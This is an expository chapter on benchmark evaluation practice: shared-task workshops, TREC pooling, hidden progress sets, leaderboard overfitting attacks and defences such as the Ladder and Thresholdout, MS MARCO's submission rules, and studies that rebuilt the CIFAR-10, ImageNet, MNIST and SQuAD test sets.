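### The workshop and the retired test

After the 2012 translation test, every group had to be represented at a workshop by someone who could explain its system and findings in detail. Sponsors were paying for methods that others could use, and a ranking would not have shown what the best groups had done. The workshop was also a check on scores, since a group that did well through some peculiarity of the test had to describe its method to competitors who had worked on the same problem.

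NIST also guarded against selective reporting in publicity. Participants could publish their own results but not claim a rank or compare their scores with other groups'. NIST wanted readers to see the full set of participants and tasks, which they would not see if a company quoted only the one comparison it had won.

Then the evaluator releases the reference answers, and the test set becomes development data. WMT's *Translation Task* page, for instance, recommended the 2014 test set to groups preparing for the following year. WMT (2026) still runs a campaign every year. Groups can tune freely to a retired test because the next official score will come from different material.

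Every group in a round gets the same questions, so none can gain an advantage from easier ones. Distribution shift can still distort comparisons between rounds, as it does in NIST's chart of speech error rates.

### Hub and spokes

By the early 1990s, speech researchers had too many different interests for one test. Some were working on unfamiliar microphones or background noise, others on adapting to a new speaker. Doddington describes a dry run in February 1992 for which the organising committee could not agree on conditions. Some members wanted groups to train on whatever data they liked, and others wanted everyone to use the same data. The committee therefore recommended several alternatives, and only two of the test sets produced results from more than one site. Two sites reported results on one of these sets, and three on the other.

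In *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues describe the solution the committee tried in November 1993. All eleven participating groups had to take a central test, the hub, which came in a large-vocabulary and a small-vocabulary version. Nine optional tests, the spokes, covered special problems.

The hub had two conditions, which satisfied both sides of the earlier argument. In the main condition, groups could use any training data. They also had to enter a controlled condition, with about 62 hours of speech for the large-vocabulary version and a common language model (statistics on which words tend to follow which) built from 35 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Differences between systems in the controlled condition came mostly from how well they modelled sound. Kubala and colleagues warn that only the controlled hub results support fair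 comparisons between groups.

The spokes compared different runs of the same system. In one spoke, people spoke into a standard microphone and one of ten others at the same time. Groups ran their systems on recordings from the other microphones with and without their method of compensating for the change in microphone, and then on the standard recording with the method on. An optional fourth run used the standard recording with the method off. Ideally, the method would bring the error rate on the other microphones down to the rate on the standard one, without raising the error rate on the standard recording. A group could have concealed such an increase by reporting only the improvement on the other microphones.

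The first trial was rushed. The committee was still changing the design two months before the test, and training data arrived late. Kubala and colleagues say that participants often did not fully understand the rules, which made some results anomalous.

### Pooling at TREC

Evaluating search needs a different procedure, because nobody can prepare a complete answer key. Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022), in *An Uncommon Task*, place TREC in the "Cranfield" tradition, in which researchers compare search methods on a shared collection of documents. Each year TREC's organisers wrote new topics, typically 50, each describing something a person wants to find. At 30 seconds per document, judging a collection of 500,000 documents for one topic would take an assessor more than 4,000 hours.

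TREC's answer was pooling. Assessors judged only the documents that at least one system had ranked near the top, often in its first 100, and the scoring treated everything else as irrelevant. In a small example with three systems and a pool of each system's first three documents, it works like this:

| System | First | Second | Third | Relevant documents in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | d1 | d2 | d3 | 2 |
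| B | d2 | d6 | d1 | 3 |
| C | d3 | d2 | d9 | 1 |

The nine places contain only five different documents: d1, d2, d3, d6 and d9. The assessor reads those five and finds d1, d2 and d6 relevant, which gives the scores in the last column.

The answers did not exist when the groups submitted their results, so they could not have leaked. But reusing the collection can penalise a new method for finding relevant documents that the original systems missed. Suppose a new system, D, returns d2, d11 and d12, all of them relevant. No assessor saw d11 or d12, so D scores one out of three instead of three out of three. If D had taken part in the original round, the assessor would have read both documents. The penalty is likely to be smaller if the original systems were more varied.

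### Progress sets

Results from NIST's translation tests were hard to compare from one year to the next. In its plan for the 2008 test, NIST (2008) introduced a "progress" test set for Arabic and Chinese, alongside the usual "current" one. Participants translated the progress set, sent in the results, and then deleted the texts and every file derived from them. They never received the reference translations. NIST encouraged only groups with a good record in earlier tests to take part, and handled newcomers case by case.

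NIST used the same progress sets again in 2009 and 2012, then published them (NIST, 2013). They contain 2,748 segments of roughly a sentence each. Because the texts did not change, neither distribution shift nor differences in difficulty could explain a rise in scores. But reusing a test requires more trust than using it once, because a group that kept a copy in 2008 would have had four years to study it.

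The arrangement also created a less obvious risk of contamination. NIST had taken the 2008 current set from the same month as the progress set, July 2007, and later released it for development. The released data could have covered the same events as the progress set, or even used similar wording. In 2012 NIST warned participants not to train on the released July 2007 data.

Even if everyone kept the promise, groups could learn a little from each official score about which methods suited these particular texts. With only three rounds in four years, they had far fewer chances to exploit this than they would with a public test set.

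### Surprise languages

In all of these tests, groups knew the task months ahead. A group that knows it will translate Arabic news can collect Arabic dictionaries and write rules for Arabic names, but its score is then a poor measure of how quickly it could handle another language. DARPA wanted to measure that speed in its TIDES programme. In 2003 it held a rehearsal with Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and then in June announced Hindi as the surprise language. Groups had about a month to gather material and build systems for translation, search and other tasks. They spent much of their early effort converting text, because Indian websites encoded Hindi characters in many incompatible ways.

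IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' counterpart of DARPA, tested searches for spoken words in recordings in its Babel programme. Groups practised on several languages and then had a short time to build a system for a language that the organisers had kept secret. The secret language was Vietnamese in 2013 and Tamil in 2014.

An ordinary blind test does nothing to prevent training on the test task. Holding back the language limits such training but can't eliminate it. The groups still knew what kind of system they would have to build and could practice building it quickly. The sponsors welcomed this preparation because they wanted systems at short notice.

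### The i-vector challenge

In late 2013 NIST tried a more open format for speaker recognition. *The 2013-2014 Speaker Recognition i-vector Machine Learning Challenge* (NIST, 2013) describes a contest based on i-vectors, lists of 600 numbers that each summarise a voice recording. NIST gave out these instead of audio so that machine-learning researchers without experience in speech could enter. Systems had to judge whether the voices matched in every pairing of 1,306 target-speaker models with 9,634 test recordings, a total of 12,582,004 trials.

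NIST put 40% of the trials into a progress part, unrelated to the progress sets in translation. Groups could submit up to ten sets of results a day, and a public scoreboard showed the best scores so far on this part. NIST used the other 60% to determine the final result after submissions closed in April 2014. Kaggle's split leaderboards work similarly.

The score combined two error rates:

cost = share of true matches missed + 100 × share of non-matches accepted

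Accepting 1% of the non-matches therefore carried the same penalty as missing every true match. NIST calculated the penalty at every possible threshold for accepting a match and recorded the lowest. This score measures how well a system could separate matches from non-matches at its ideal threshold, which a real user could not find without knowing the answers.

In a talk recorded by SuperLectures, NIST's presenter reported more than 8,000 submissions from 105 sites. Scores improved for about six weeks and then levelled off. The ten best systems all did better on the final part than on the progress part. The presenter suggested random variation as the reason but was not sure. He did not say whether the systems' rankings on the two parts agreed.

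If groups had badly overfitted to the scoreboard, their final scores would probably have been worse, so the result is mildly reassuring. But the final trials may have been easier. A better check would be to see whether the leading groups' advantage over NIST's baseline system, which nobody had tuned to the scoreboard, shrank on the final part.

NIST split the trial pairs at random, so the same speakers appeared in both the progress and final parts, which makes any agreement between results on the two parts less informative. Each speaker model would have had about 3,850 trials in the progress part and 5,780 in the final part. A group that had tuned its system to these particular voices would have kept most of the benefit in the final result. NIST would have needed different speakers in the final part to detect such tuning. The presenter said that NIST might in future use one data set for repeated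 submissions and hold out another with limited exposure.

NIST nevertheless used a similar format for a translation challenge in 2015–16. It kept the test open for six months instead of the usual week, allowed up to five submissions a day, and gave feedback on 40% of the test set. This let more groups take part but removed much of the protection that a short window provides.

### What a new test cannot prevent

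A campaign uses up its test material, and good material is expensive. Doddington explains that transcribing spontaneous speech is slow and costly, whereas for read speech the script in effect serves as the transcript. The committee that designed the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, chaired by Janet Baker, therefore planned to use read speech for most of the training data and spontaneous speech for most of the test data, a small share of the total. NIST economized on its 2012 translation test by having people translate the English references from its old progress sets into Arabic, Chinese, Dari, Farsi and Korean. This gave it source texts in five languages for the same English answers, but the source texts were themselves translations, which may differ from what people write in those languages.

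Cost also encourages organisers to return to the same source, such as the same news agencies or newspaper. Each year's stories are new, but their style and typical subjects change little. Groups keep whatever worked on last year's stories, and much of it works on this year's too. A new test from the same source can't reveal this specialisation, because the gains are real on that source, though they may disappear on a different kind of text. One of the 1993 spokes would have measured this by testing systems on articles from a San Jose newspaper that they had not trained on, but no group entered it.

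Announcing the task in advance has a similar effect. If every group prepares for the same format and vocabulary, the ranking may still be fair, but all the scores can be better than a user would get. For the controlled condition of the small-vocabulary hub test in 1993, the organisers built the 5,000-word vocabulary by starting with all the words in the test texts and adding common words until the list was full. Apart from a few words that people misread, the test therefore contained no words missing from the list, whereas almost any newspaper article that the organisers had not chosen would have contained some.

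## How repeated use of a test set gives its answers away

New test material is expensive, so most benchmarks keep the same test set for years. Some organisers hide the answers and return only scores. Each score still reveals a little about the answers, and how much this damages the test depends mainly on whether people use earlier scores to decide what to submit next.

### Systems fixed in advance

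Suppose a research group hands over k finished systems at once, before it has seen any scores. The organiser runs them all on n questions from a large population of similar ones. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far one system's score is likely to be from its true accuracy over the whole population. The chance of a gap larger than ε is at most

2e^(−2ε²n)

The chance that at least one of the k systems has such a gap can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most k times this expression. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the same bound. To find a gap that all k systems will stay within with probability 1 − d, set 2ke^(−2ε²n) equal to d and solve for ε:

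ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 questions and d = 0.05, the gap is 4.3 percentage points for one system, 7.3 points for 1,000 systems and 9.4 points for a million. A group that picks the best of 1,000 systems will overstate that system's accuracy by at most about 7 points, 19 times out of 20. The number of systems has so little effect because it is inside the logarithm, while the number of questions is outside it.

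### When earlier scores influence later systems

The sum in that argument runs over a list of systems, and the list has to exist before anyone sees a score. If the group builds its second system after seeing the first score, the list must include every system it might have built in response to every possible score. A test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so there could be 1,001 different second systems, about a million third systems, and so on. After k rounds the list has roughly (n + 1)^k entries. With that number in place of k, the formula gives a gap of about

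√(k ln(n + 1) / (2n))

The k is now outside the logarithm. For 1,000 submissions on 1,000 questions, the bound is more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Nobody builds a different system for every possible score, so the bound may be too pessimistic, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no skill and produces large errors in practice.

### A majority vote of random guesses

The attacker faces a test of yes/no questions and submits random answer sheets. By luck, some get slightly more than half the answers right. Blum and Hardt have the attacker keep those and throw away the rest. A slightly stronger version also uses the bad sheets, by reversing every answer on them, so that a sheet with 48% right becomes one with 52% right. The attacker then answers each question the way most of the sheets do. Here is a tiny case, chosen to work out neatly:

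| Sheet | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| A | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3/5 |
| B, which scored 1/5, reversed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4/5 |
| C | no | no | yes | no | no | 3/5 |
| Majority of A, B and C | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 5/5 |

On a test of n questions, the score of a random sheet averages 1/2, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After the attacker reverses the sheets that score below 1/2, every sheet scores at least 1/2, and the average is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations higher. For 1,000 questions that is 1.26 percentage points, so a sheet has, on average, a 51.26% chance of being right about any given question.

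That is a tiny advantage, but it adds up over many sheets. If each of k sheets is right with probability 1/2 + g, the number of correct votes on a question averages k/2 + gk, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right if the correct votes exceed k/2, so the average is gk/(√k/2), or 2g√k, standard deviations on the safe side. Putting in g = √(2/π)/(2√n) gives

expected accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

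where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its average. On 1,000 questions the attacker's score is about 60% after 100 submissions, 79% after 1,000 and over 99% after 10,000. On new questions the method still scores 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing except these particular answers.

Blum and Hardt simulated their version of the attack with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which were used to compute the leaderboard score. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The leaderboard score improved steadily while the score on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

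An even simpler attack is to change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down, which reveals all 1,000 answers in about 1,000 submissions. Rounding scores to the nearest whole point would usually hide a change of one answer. Rounding is much less effective against the majority vote, which still works if scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or about 3 points on this test. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop either attack.

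### How ordinary research does something similar

Few researchers submit random answers. But if they keep every change that raises the score, as the developers in the chemistry example did, some of those changes will have helped only by chance. Keeping those changes has the same effect as keeping the lucky sheets.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how far a sensible-looking procedure can go wrong. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label that was effectively a coin toss. Their imaginary analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, then dropped any whose correlation in the held-out data was weak or had the opposite sign. From the remaining attributes, she used the 500 with the strongest training correlations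 to build a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same held-out data.

The classifier scored more than 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on fresh examples. As a precaution, the analyst had checked every attribute on data she hadn't trained on. But the attributes were unrelated to the labels, so her check selected those that matched the labels by chance. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and checking, would not have helped, because she would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and measure the classifier.

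The formulas show how bad adaptive overfitting can get, but real research is usually a much weaker form of the attack. Two good systems agree on most questions, so comparing their scores gives researchers information only about the questions where they disagree. Researchers also have reasons for their changes besides the score, and they make many of their choices on development data. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in the Kaggle competitions they studied.

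### Caps and split leaderboards

One remedy is to stop people from adapting to test results at all. Hardt mentions pre-registration, in which researchers specify the whole experiment before they see any results. NIST's rule that each group name its primary system in advance was a version of this. Pre-registration suits an annual campaign, but people use a leaderboard to try something, see the score and try again.

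Organisers can instead cap the number of submissions. The attack's gain depends on k/n, so a cap on k limits the gain. Someone who can submit twice a month for a year gets 24 attempts, enough to raise the accuracy of random guesses on 1,000 yes/no questions from 50% to about 55%. With five accounts, the same person gets 120 attempts and reaches 61%. A cap therefore works only if the organiser knows who is submitting, and it also slows honest participants.

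Kaggle caps submissions and also splits its test set, using one part for immediate scores and the other for the final ranking. Its Photo Quality Prediction competition used 3,600 examples for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final one. Two hundred teams made 1,830 submissions. They could overfit to the public examples, but they learned nothing about the ones that determined their final scores.

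The split protects the final ranking but not the public one, which competitors and spectators follow for months. It also works only once, because the second part starts to reveal its answers too if the organiser keeps the competition open and keeps returning scores from it. A permanent benchmark has no closing date and so no obvious time to use the second part.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep the public leaderboard accurate while it is in use. The organiser chooses a step, say 1 point, and follows the same procedure for every submission:

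1. Score the submission on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the participant's displayed best by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and display it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again and reveal nothing else.

If the displayed best is 80%, submissions that score 62% and 80.6% both get the reply "80%". A submission at 81.4% changes the display to 81%. One at 81.9% then leaves it there, because it isn't more than a point better. The participant never learns which unsuccessful attempts came close, so most attempts are useless for building a majority vote.

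The error bound comes from counting possible histories, as before. If the step is η (0.01 for 1 point), the display can rise only about 1/η times. Each rise can happen at any of k submissions and lead to any of about 1/η values. That makes about k/η possibilities for each rise and (k/η)^(1/η) for the whole history. Put into the formula for fixed systems, this gives an error of roughly

√(ln(k/η) / (2ηn))

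The display itself can also be off by a step, which adds another η. A small step allows more rises and therefore more leakage, while a large step makes the display coarse. The total is near its lowest when the two errors are about equal. Squaring both and multiplying by η then makes η³ about ln(k/η)/n, apart from a constant. Blum and Hardt's result is an error of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions is inside the logarithm again, so a participant gains very little by making more of them. But the cube root makes the guarantee weak on small tests. For 1,000 submissions on 1,000 questions, and ignoring the constant, the expression is 24 points, not much less than the 29 points by which the majority-vote attack inflates an ordinary leaderboard in the same conditions. With a million questions, the expression would be under 3 points.

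These guarantees cover the worst possible strategy, and the Ladder did far better in simulation. Blum and Hardt tested a version that needs no fixed step. It compares each new submission with the best one question by question, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. This resembles NIST's matched-pairs test with a much lower threshold. They call it a heuristic because participants who adapt to earlier scores violate the test's assumptions. When they ran their attack against it, the score was inflated no more than they would expect from the luckiest of k random sheets. Among 1,000 random sheets, only seven or eight on average set a new record, so the attacker has only those to combine.

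They also replayed 1,785 submissions from the photo competition. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few statistically insignificant swaps among the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder didn't harm the ranking but doesn't show that it was needed.

Like a cap on submissions, the Ladder is less effective if someone opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of for each team, which removes the need to trust that every team has only one account.

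*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved the bound by adding randomness to the procedure, which reduces the error from order 1/n^(1/3) to order 1/n^0.4, ignoring logarithms. On a test of 1,000 questions, ignoring constants as well, the error falls from 10 percentage points to 6. The ordinary sampling rate, 1/√n, would give 3. The paper also shows that any further progress would improve on the best known results for the more general problem of answering a long series of questions about one data set when each question can depend on earlier answers.

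### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, had already shown that the number of questions that can in principle be answered accurately from a data set grows exponentially with its size, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. But the methods that achieve this are too slow to use. Other researchers then showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no fast method can accurately answer many more than n² such questions, where n is the number of data points. The Ladder avoids this limit by not giving every submission its own score.

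Thresholdout, the algorithm that Dwork and colleagues proposed the following year, avoids it differently. The analyst can do whatever she likes with the training data, but gets information about the held-out data only through a program. The organiser sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget. For each system the analyst wants to check, the program does this:

1. It calculates the system's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
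2. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the gap between the two scores with the result.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, deducts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If an analyst's systems don't overfit, the program keeps returning numbers she could have calculated herself, and she learns only that the gap was small. She can go on almost indefinitely, because the budget shrinks only when the program has to correct a number.

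The noise prevents her from working out individual answers. One question changes a score by only 1/n, and the noise is large enough to obscure that change, so the replies would be almost as likely if any single held-out answer were different. This property is called differential privacy, and statisticians also use it to publish figures about a population without exposing individuals. It protects a test set in much the same way, because a system built from replies that hardly depend on any one question can't be closely fitted to that set of questions.

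In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout stopped the false 63% accuracy from appearing. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had a weak but real relation to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise that Thresholdout adds.

It does make the answers less precise. With a threshold of 4 points, the reported score can be 4 points off even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas teams at the top of a leaderboard are often less than one point apart. The proven guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose an organiser wants to check 1,000 systems, allow ten corrections, and have every reply within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. To meet the conditions in the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, the organiser would need about 69 million held-out examples. The formula at the start of this section requires about 2,100 for 1,000 systems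 fixed in advance.

The constants in the proof are very conservative. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues used much less noise than the theorem requires, with only 10,000 held-out examples, and saw essentially no overfitting. But the proof does not cover those settings, so an organiser who copies them is relying on the experiments alone.

### Plugging leaks at MS MARCO

The organisers of one busy leaderboard have described how they dealt with these problems. MS MARCO is a collection of search data from Microsoft, built on questions people typed into Bing. In the passage-ranking task, a system has to find the right passage for each question among 8.8 million. It gets full marks if the right passage comes first, half if second, a third if third, and nothing if below tenth. The 6,837 evaluation questions are public, but the organisers keep the right passages secret. They opened this leaderboard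 in late 2018 and a similar one for whole documents in August 2020.

Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, compare leaderboards with TREC, where every group submits before anyone sees a score. They call TREC a simultaneous game and a leaderboard a sequential one, because everyone can see each result before the next submission. This helps the field move quickly, and they did not want researchers to wait a year for feedback when a model could be out of date in six months. Seeing each result also means that groups can overfit together, even if no single group submits many times.

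Lin and colleagues give the example of a leading group that publishes its code. A second group runs the same code with a different random seed, the number that sets the model's random starting point, and happens to score slightly higher. A third does the same. Each group has submitted only once, but together they have selected the seed that happens to score best on the test set. Lin and colleagues conclude that reproducibility, which researchers normally want, can make results on a popular leaderboard less valid.

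The rules grew out of problems as they came up:

- Each team may submit at most two runs in any 30 days, and no runs that differ only in details such as the random seed. Teams that want to compare small variants must use the development set.
- Teams encrypt their runs, and only the organisers can read them. NIST publishes old TREC runs, but on a leaderboard that is still open, anyone could combine the best runs into a new entry. Several leading teams did this near the end of a competition run by Netflix, and it is close to a majority-vote attack with good answer sheets in place of random ones.
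- Every team must identify itself. Some organisations had submitted under vague names from throwaway accounts, then asked to put their real name on the entry if it did well. A team can stay anonymous on the leaderboard for up to nine months while a paper is under review, but the organisers must know who it is.

Most of this depends on trust and judgment. The organisers argued at length about what counts as one team, since a large company may have several groups that work independently, and a senior researcher may belong to more than one. Scripts handle most of the processing of a submission, but an organiser has to start them, so that a person can check that the team has followed the rules. The rules were also introduced late, so early participants submitted more often than the cap would have allowed, and some of the old anonymous entries can no longer be traced to anyone.

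By April 2022 the MS MARCO passage leaderboard had received 161 submissions. On a yes/no test with the same number of questions, a deliberate majority-vote attack with that many attempts would gain only about 5 points. The comparison is rough because MS MARCO's task is different, but it suggests that the size of the test and the modest number of submissions gave a fair amount of protection against overfitting.

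There is little evidence that the rules themselves worked. Lin and colleagues take some reassurance about overfitting from an analysis in *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021), which found that the ranking stayed much the same when the evaluation questions were repeatedly resampled. This reassurance is weak because every resample is drawn from the same questions, so a system that had overfitted to them would do well each time. Craswell and colleagues acknowledge that a stable leaderboard can still be overfitted, and say they also monitor a private one.

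Lin and colleagues also compared scores on the evaluation questions with scores on the development questions, whose answers are public. The evaluation scores were usually lower, and for documents the gap had grown somewhat over time, which may mean that groups were overfitting to the development set. The researchers saw nothing alarming. But overfitting to both sets would raise both scores, and the effects would partly cancel in the gap, so a modest gap doesn't rule out leaks from the evaluation set.

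The organisers had two more ambitious ideas. The first was for teams to submit a working program instead of its output, so that the organisers could run it on private questions. Researchers liked this in principle but showed no interest in doing the extra work, and companies were likely to object to handing over their code. The second was to replace the evaluation questions every quarter, which would have combined quick feedback with something close to a series of blind tests. The organisers saw no fundamental objection to this but had not found the resources to do it.

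### Why organisers seldom use the algorithms

MS MARCO relied on submission caps, identity checks and secrecy, and Kaggle on submission caps and a split test set. Neither adopted the Ladder or Thresholdout. Few organisers do, for good reasons. Progress on a benchmark often consists of many gains of a fraction of a point, and both algorithms are designed not to confirm gains that small. Researchers also want exact scores for their papers. Thresholdout needs a training score for comparison, and companies that build language models don't share a common training set. A public development set could be used instead, but its answers may be in the models' training data.

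Organisers may also think the danger of overfitting is too small to justify imposing the Ladder's rule. Blum and Hardt offer an explanation of why overfitting is often mild. If researchers check only whether a new system's test score is well above the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, they are in effect already following the rule.

Limiting submissions or adding noise to the results requires an organiser who keeps the answers private and scores every entry. For most benchmarks, the answers are public and groups score themselves, so nobody can do either.

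Even then, these methods control only what people learn from scores. MS MARCO's evaluation questions are public, so a group could have hired people to find the right passages and trained on the results without submitting anything. A model whose training text included the answers would get an inflated score on its first submission, and the Ladder would show it as a large improvement.

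## What happened when old test sets were rebuilt

In the worst case, repeated use makes a test score worthless. To measure the harm in practice, several groups of researchers built new test sets, following the procedure for an old one as closely as they could, and ran systems from the research literature on both. The table gives the results for five well-known tests. Two of them use the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's output that is correct with the share of the correct answer it found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

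| Test | Task | Systems | Scores on the new set | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | name the object in a tiny photograph | 34 | accuracy 3 to 15 points lower | no system moved more than four places |
| ImageNet | name the object in a larger photograph | over 60 | accuracy 11 to 14 points lower | few changes |
| MNIST | read a handwritten digit | ten types | error rate 0.1 to 0.4 points higher | almost identical |
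| SQuAD | find the answer to a question in a passage | over 100 | F1 1.5 points lower on average | mostly small changes |
| CoNLL-2003 | find names in news stories | over 20 | F1 from 20% lower to 1% higher | changes of up to 11 places |

### Photographs

Recht and colleagues thought CIFAR-10 was a likely place to find adaptive overfitting because it is small enough for almost anyone to experiment with, and researchers had been tuning systems on it for nearly ten years. Its pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. The researchers worked out which keywords had produced the pictures in each of the ten categories and drew 2,000 new pictures in the same proportions. The most common keyword among the airplanes was "stealth bomber", for example, so a new set full of airliners would not have been comparable. One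 researcher picked pictures following the original instructions, and another checked them. They ran no systems on the pictures until the set was complete, so the systems' mistakes could not influence which pictures they chose.

Every system was less accurate on the new test images. On CIFAR-10, the best system's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the weakest's from 83.3% to 67.9%, though both kept their ranks. On ImageNet, the top system fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third. Recht and colleagues also measured how often the right label was among a system's first five guesses, and there the best ImageNet system lost 6 points, about as much as the field had gained in five years.

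The researchers then tested whether reuse of the old test sets had caused the drop. For CIFAR-10, they moved the old test pictures into the training data and held out a fifth of the original training pictures as a test. If developers had fitted their systems' settings specifically to the old test pictures, the systems should have done worse on the held-out training pictures. VGG, a widely used network, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five possible splits, 93.6% on the old test and 84.9% on the new one. Two other CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network showed the same pattern. This is better evidence than the comparison of old and new systems, because it could also reveal overfitting that affected every system equally. It isn't conclusive, since developers had also watched how well their systems learned the training pictures.

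The remaining possibility is that the new pictures were harder. There is direct evidence of this for ImageNet, where the drop in accuracy depended heavily on how often crowd workers had picked the images. For CIFAR-10, nobody has identified the difference. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures in each set that were hardest for the systems, and on average did slightly better on the new ones. Networks trained to tell the two sets apart were right at most 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding half the new pictures to the training data raised VGG's accuracy on the other half by no more than half a point.

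Recht and colleagues do offer a simple model of how harder pictures could lower scores so unevenly without changing the ranking. Each system has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is again the normal probability. If difficulties have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the system's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

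If every picture becomes harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every system, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On CIFAR-10 it fell by about 0.45 for the best system and 0.50 for the weakest. A nearly uniform increase in difficulty can therefore account for both the best system's 3-point drop in accuracy and the weakest's 15-point drop, because Φ is almost flat near 100%, where the same shift lowers accuracy less.

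A slope above 1 between old and new scores is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because harder pictures would produce one anyway. Researchers often cite such slopes as a sign that later systems had not overfitted. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test came with 1.7 points on the new one. After the scores are converted with Φ⁻¹, the slope between the weakest and the best CIFAR-10 system is about 1.04. On ImageNet, the slope between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the best system is about 0.94. Large overfitting in the later systems would have made these slopes much lower. The ImageNet slope is compatible with slight overfitting, but a wider spread of difficulty in the new set would have the same effect.

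### The lost digits

A cleaner experiment would use unseen test data from the original collection. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test images of handwritten digits in 1994 but released only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow, and the other 50,000 went missing. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recreated them from NIST's original scans. They started from a two-paragraph description of the original processing and a piece of code that survived in an old software library, then adjusted their procedure until its output matched the published training images almost pixel for pixel.

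LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s, got 0.82% of the official test digits wrong and 0.81% of the recreated versions of the same digits, so the reconstruction made almost no difference. It got 1.08% of the 50,000 lost digits wrong. Other systems also did slightly worse on the lost digits, and the system that did best on the official digits also did best on these.

The increase may not be due to overfitting. Another method in the study, k-nearest neighbours, labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, and its main setting is how many of them to use. With so little to tune, it has few ways to overfit, yet its error rate rose from 2.95% to 3.19%, about as many points as LeNet-5's. The released digits may have been a little easy. They were not a random sample of the 60,000, since 48 Census Bureau employees had written almost half of them, very neatly. But LeNet-5's errors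 increased by about a third and those of k-nearest neighbours by only 8%, so some overfitting by the more heavily tuned systems is possible. Even if overfitting caused the whole increase, the error rate rose by about a quarter of a percentage point after 25 years.

Kaggle's final leaderboards also use unseen data from the same source, and Roelofs and colleagues examined over a hundred of its competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes their result as surprising and reports that public scores predicted the order of the private ones remarkably well. A later review of the platform, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), likewise found that the two scores generally rise together over a competition, though with considerable variation. There were exceptions, and Blum and Hardt mention numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums about overfitting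 to the public leaderboard. Kaggle competitions last only months, and most attract much less work than ImageNet did, so they are a milder test of reuse.

### Questions about a passage

As of 2019, all the evidence from heavily used benchmarks concerned images. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied SQuAD, in which a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and marks the words that answer a question. They took 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, in the versions online when SQuAD was released in June 2016. Crowd workers then wrote 7,938 questions under nearly the same instructions and for the same pay, adjusted for inflation. SQuAD's organisers had required entrants to upload working programs, so Miller and colleagues could run over a hundred of them as submitted.

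The average difference of 1.5 points is small, but the better systems' scores fell more. XLNet, the leader, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while BiDAF, a much older type of system, fell from 77.2 to 76.5. Across all systems, each extra point on the old test came with 0.92 points on the new one. This slope is below 1, the direction adaptive overfitting would push it.

The researchers also answered about a thousand questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training examples. They scored 95.1 on the old questions and 92.4 on the new ones, almost exactly the same as XLNet. They had not spent years adapting to the old questions, so the new questions were probably a little harder, or their reference answers a little harder to match, for anyone near the top of the scale. That would also explain the low slope without any overfitting.

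Miller and colleagues also had workers write questions about other kinds of text:

| Source of the passages | Average loss, systems | Average loss, people |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Switching from Wikipedia to Amazon product reviews would have lowered a SQuAD system's score over ten times as much as switching to new Wikipedia questions. XLNet lost its lead and came fifth on the Amazon questions.

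### Names in the news

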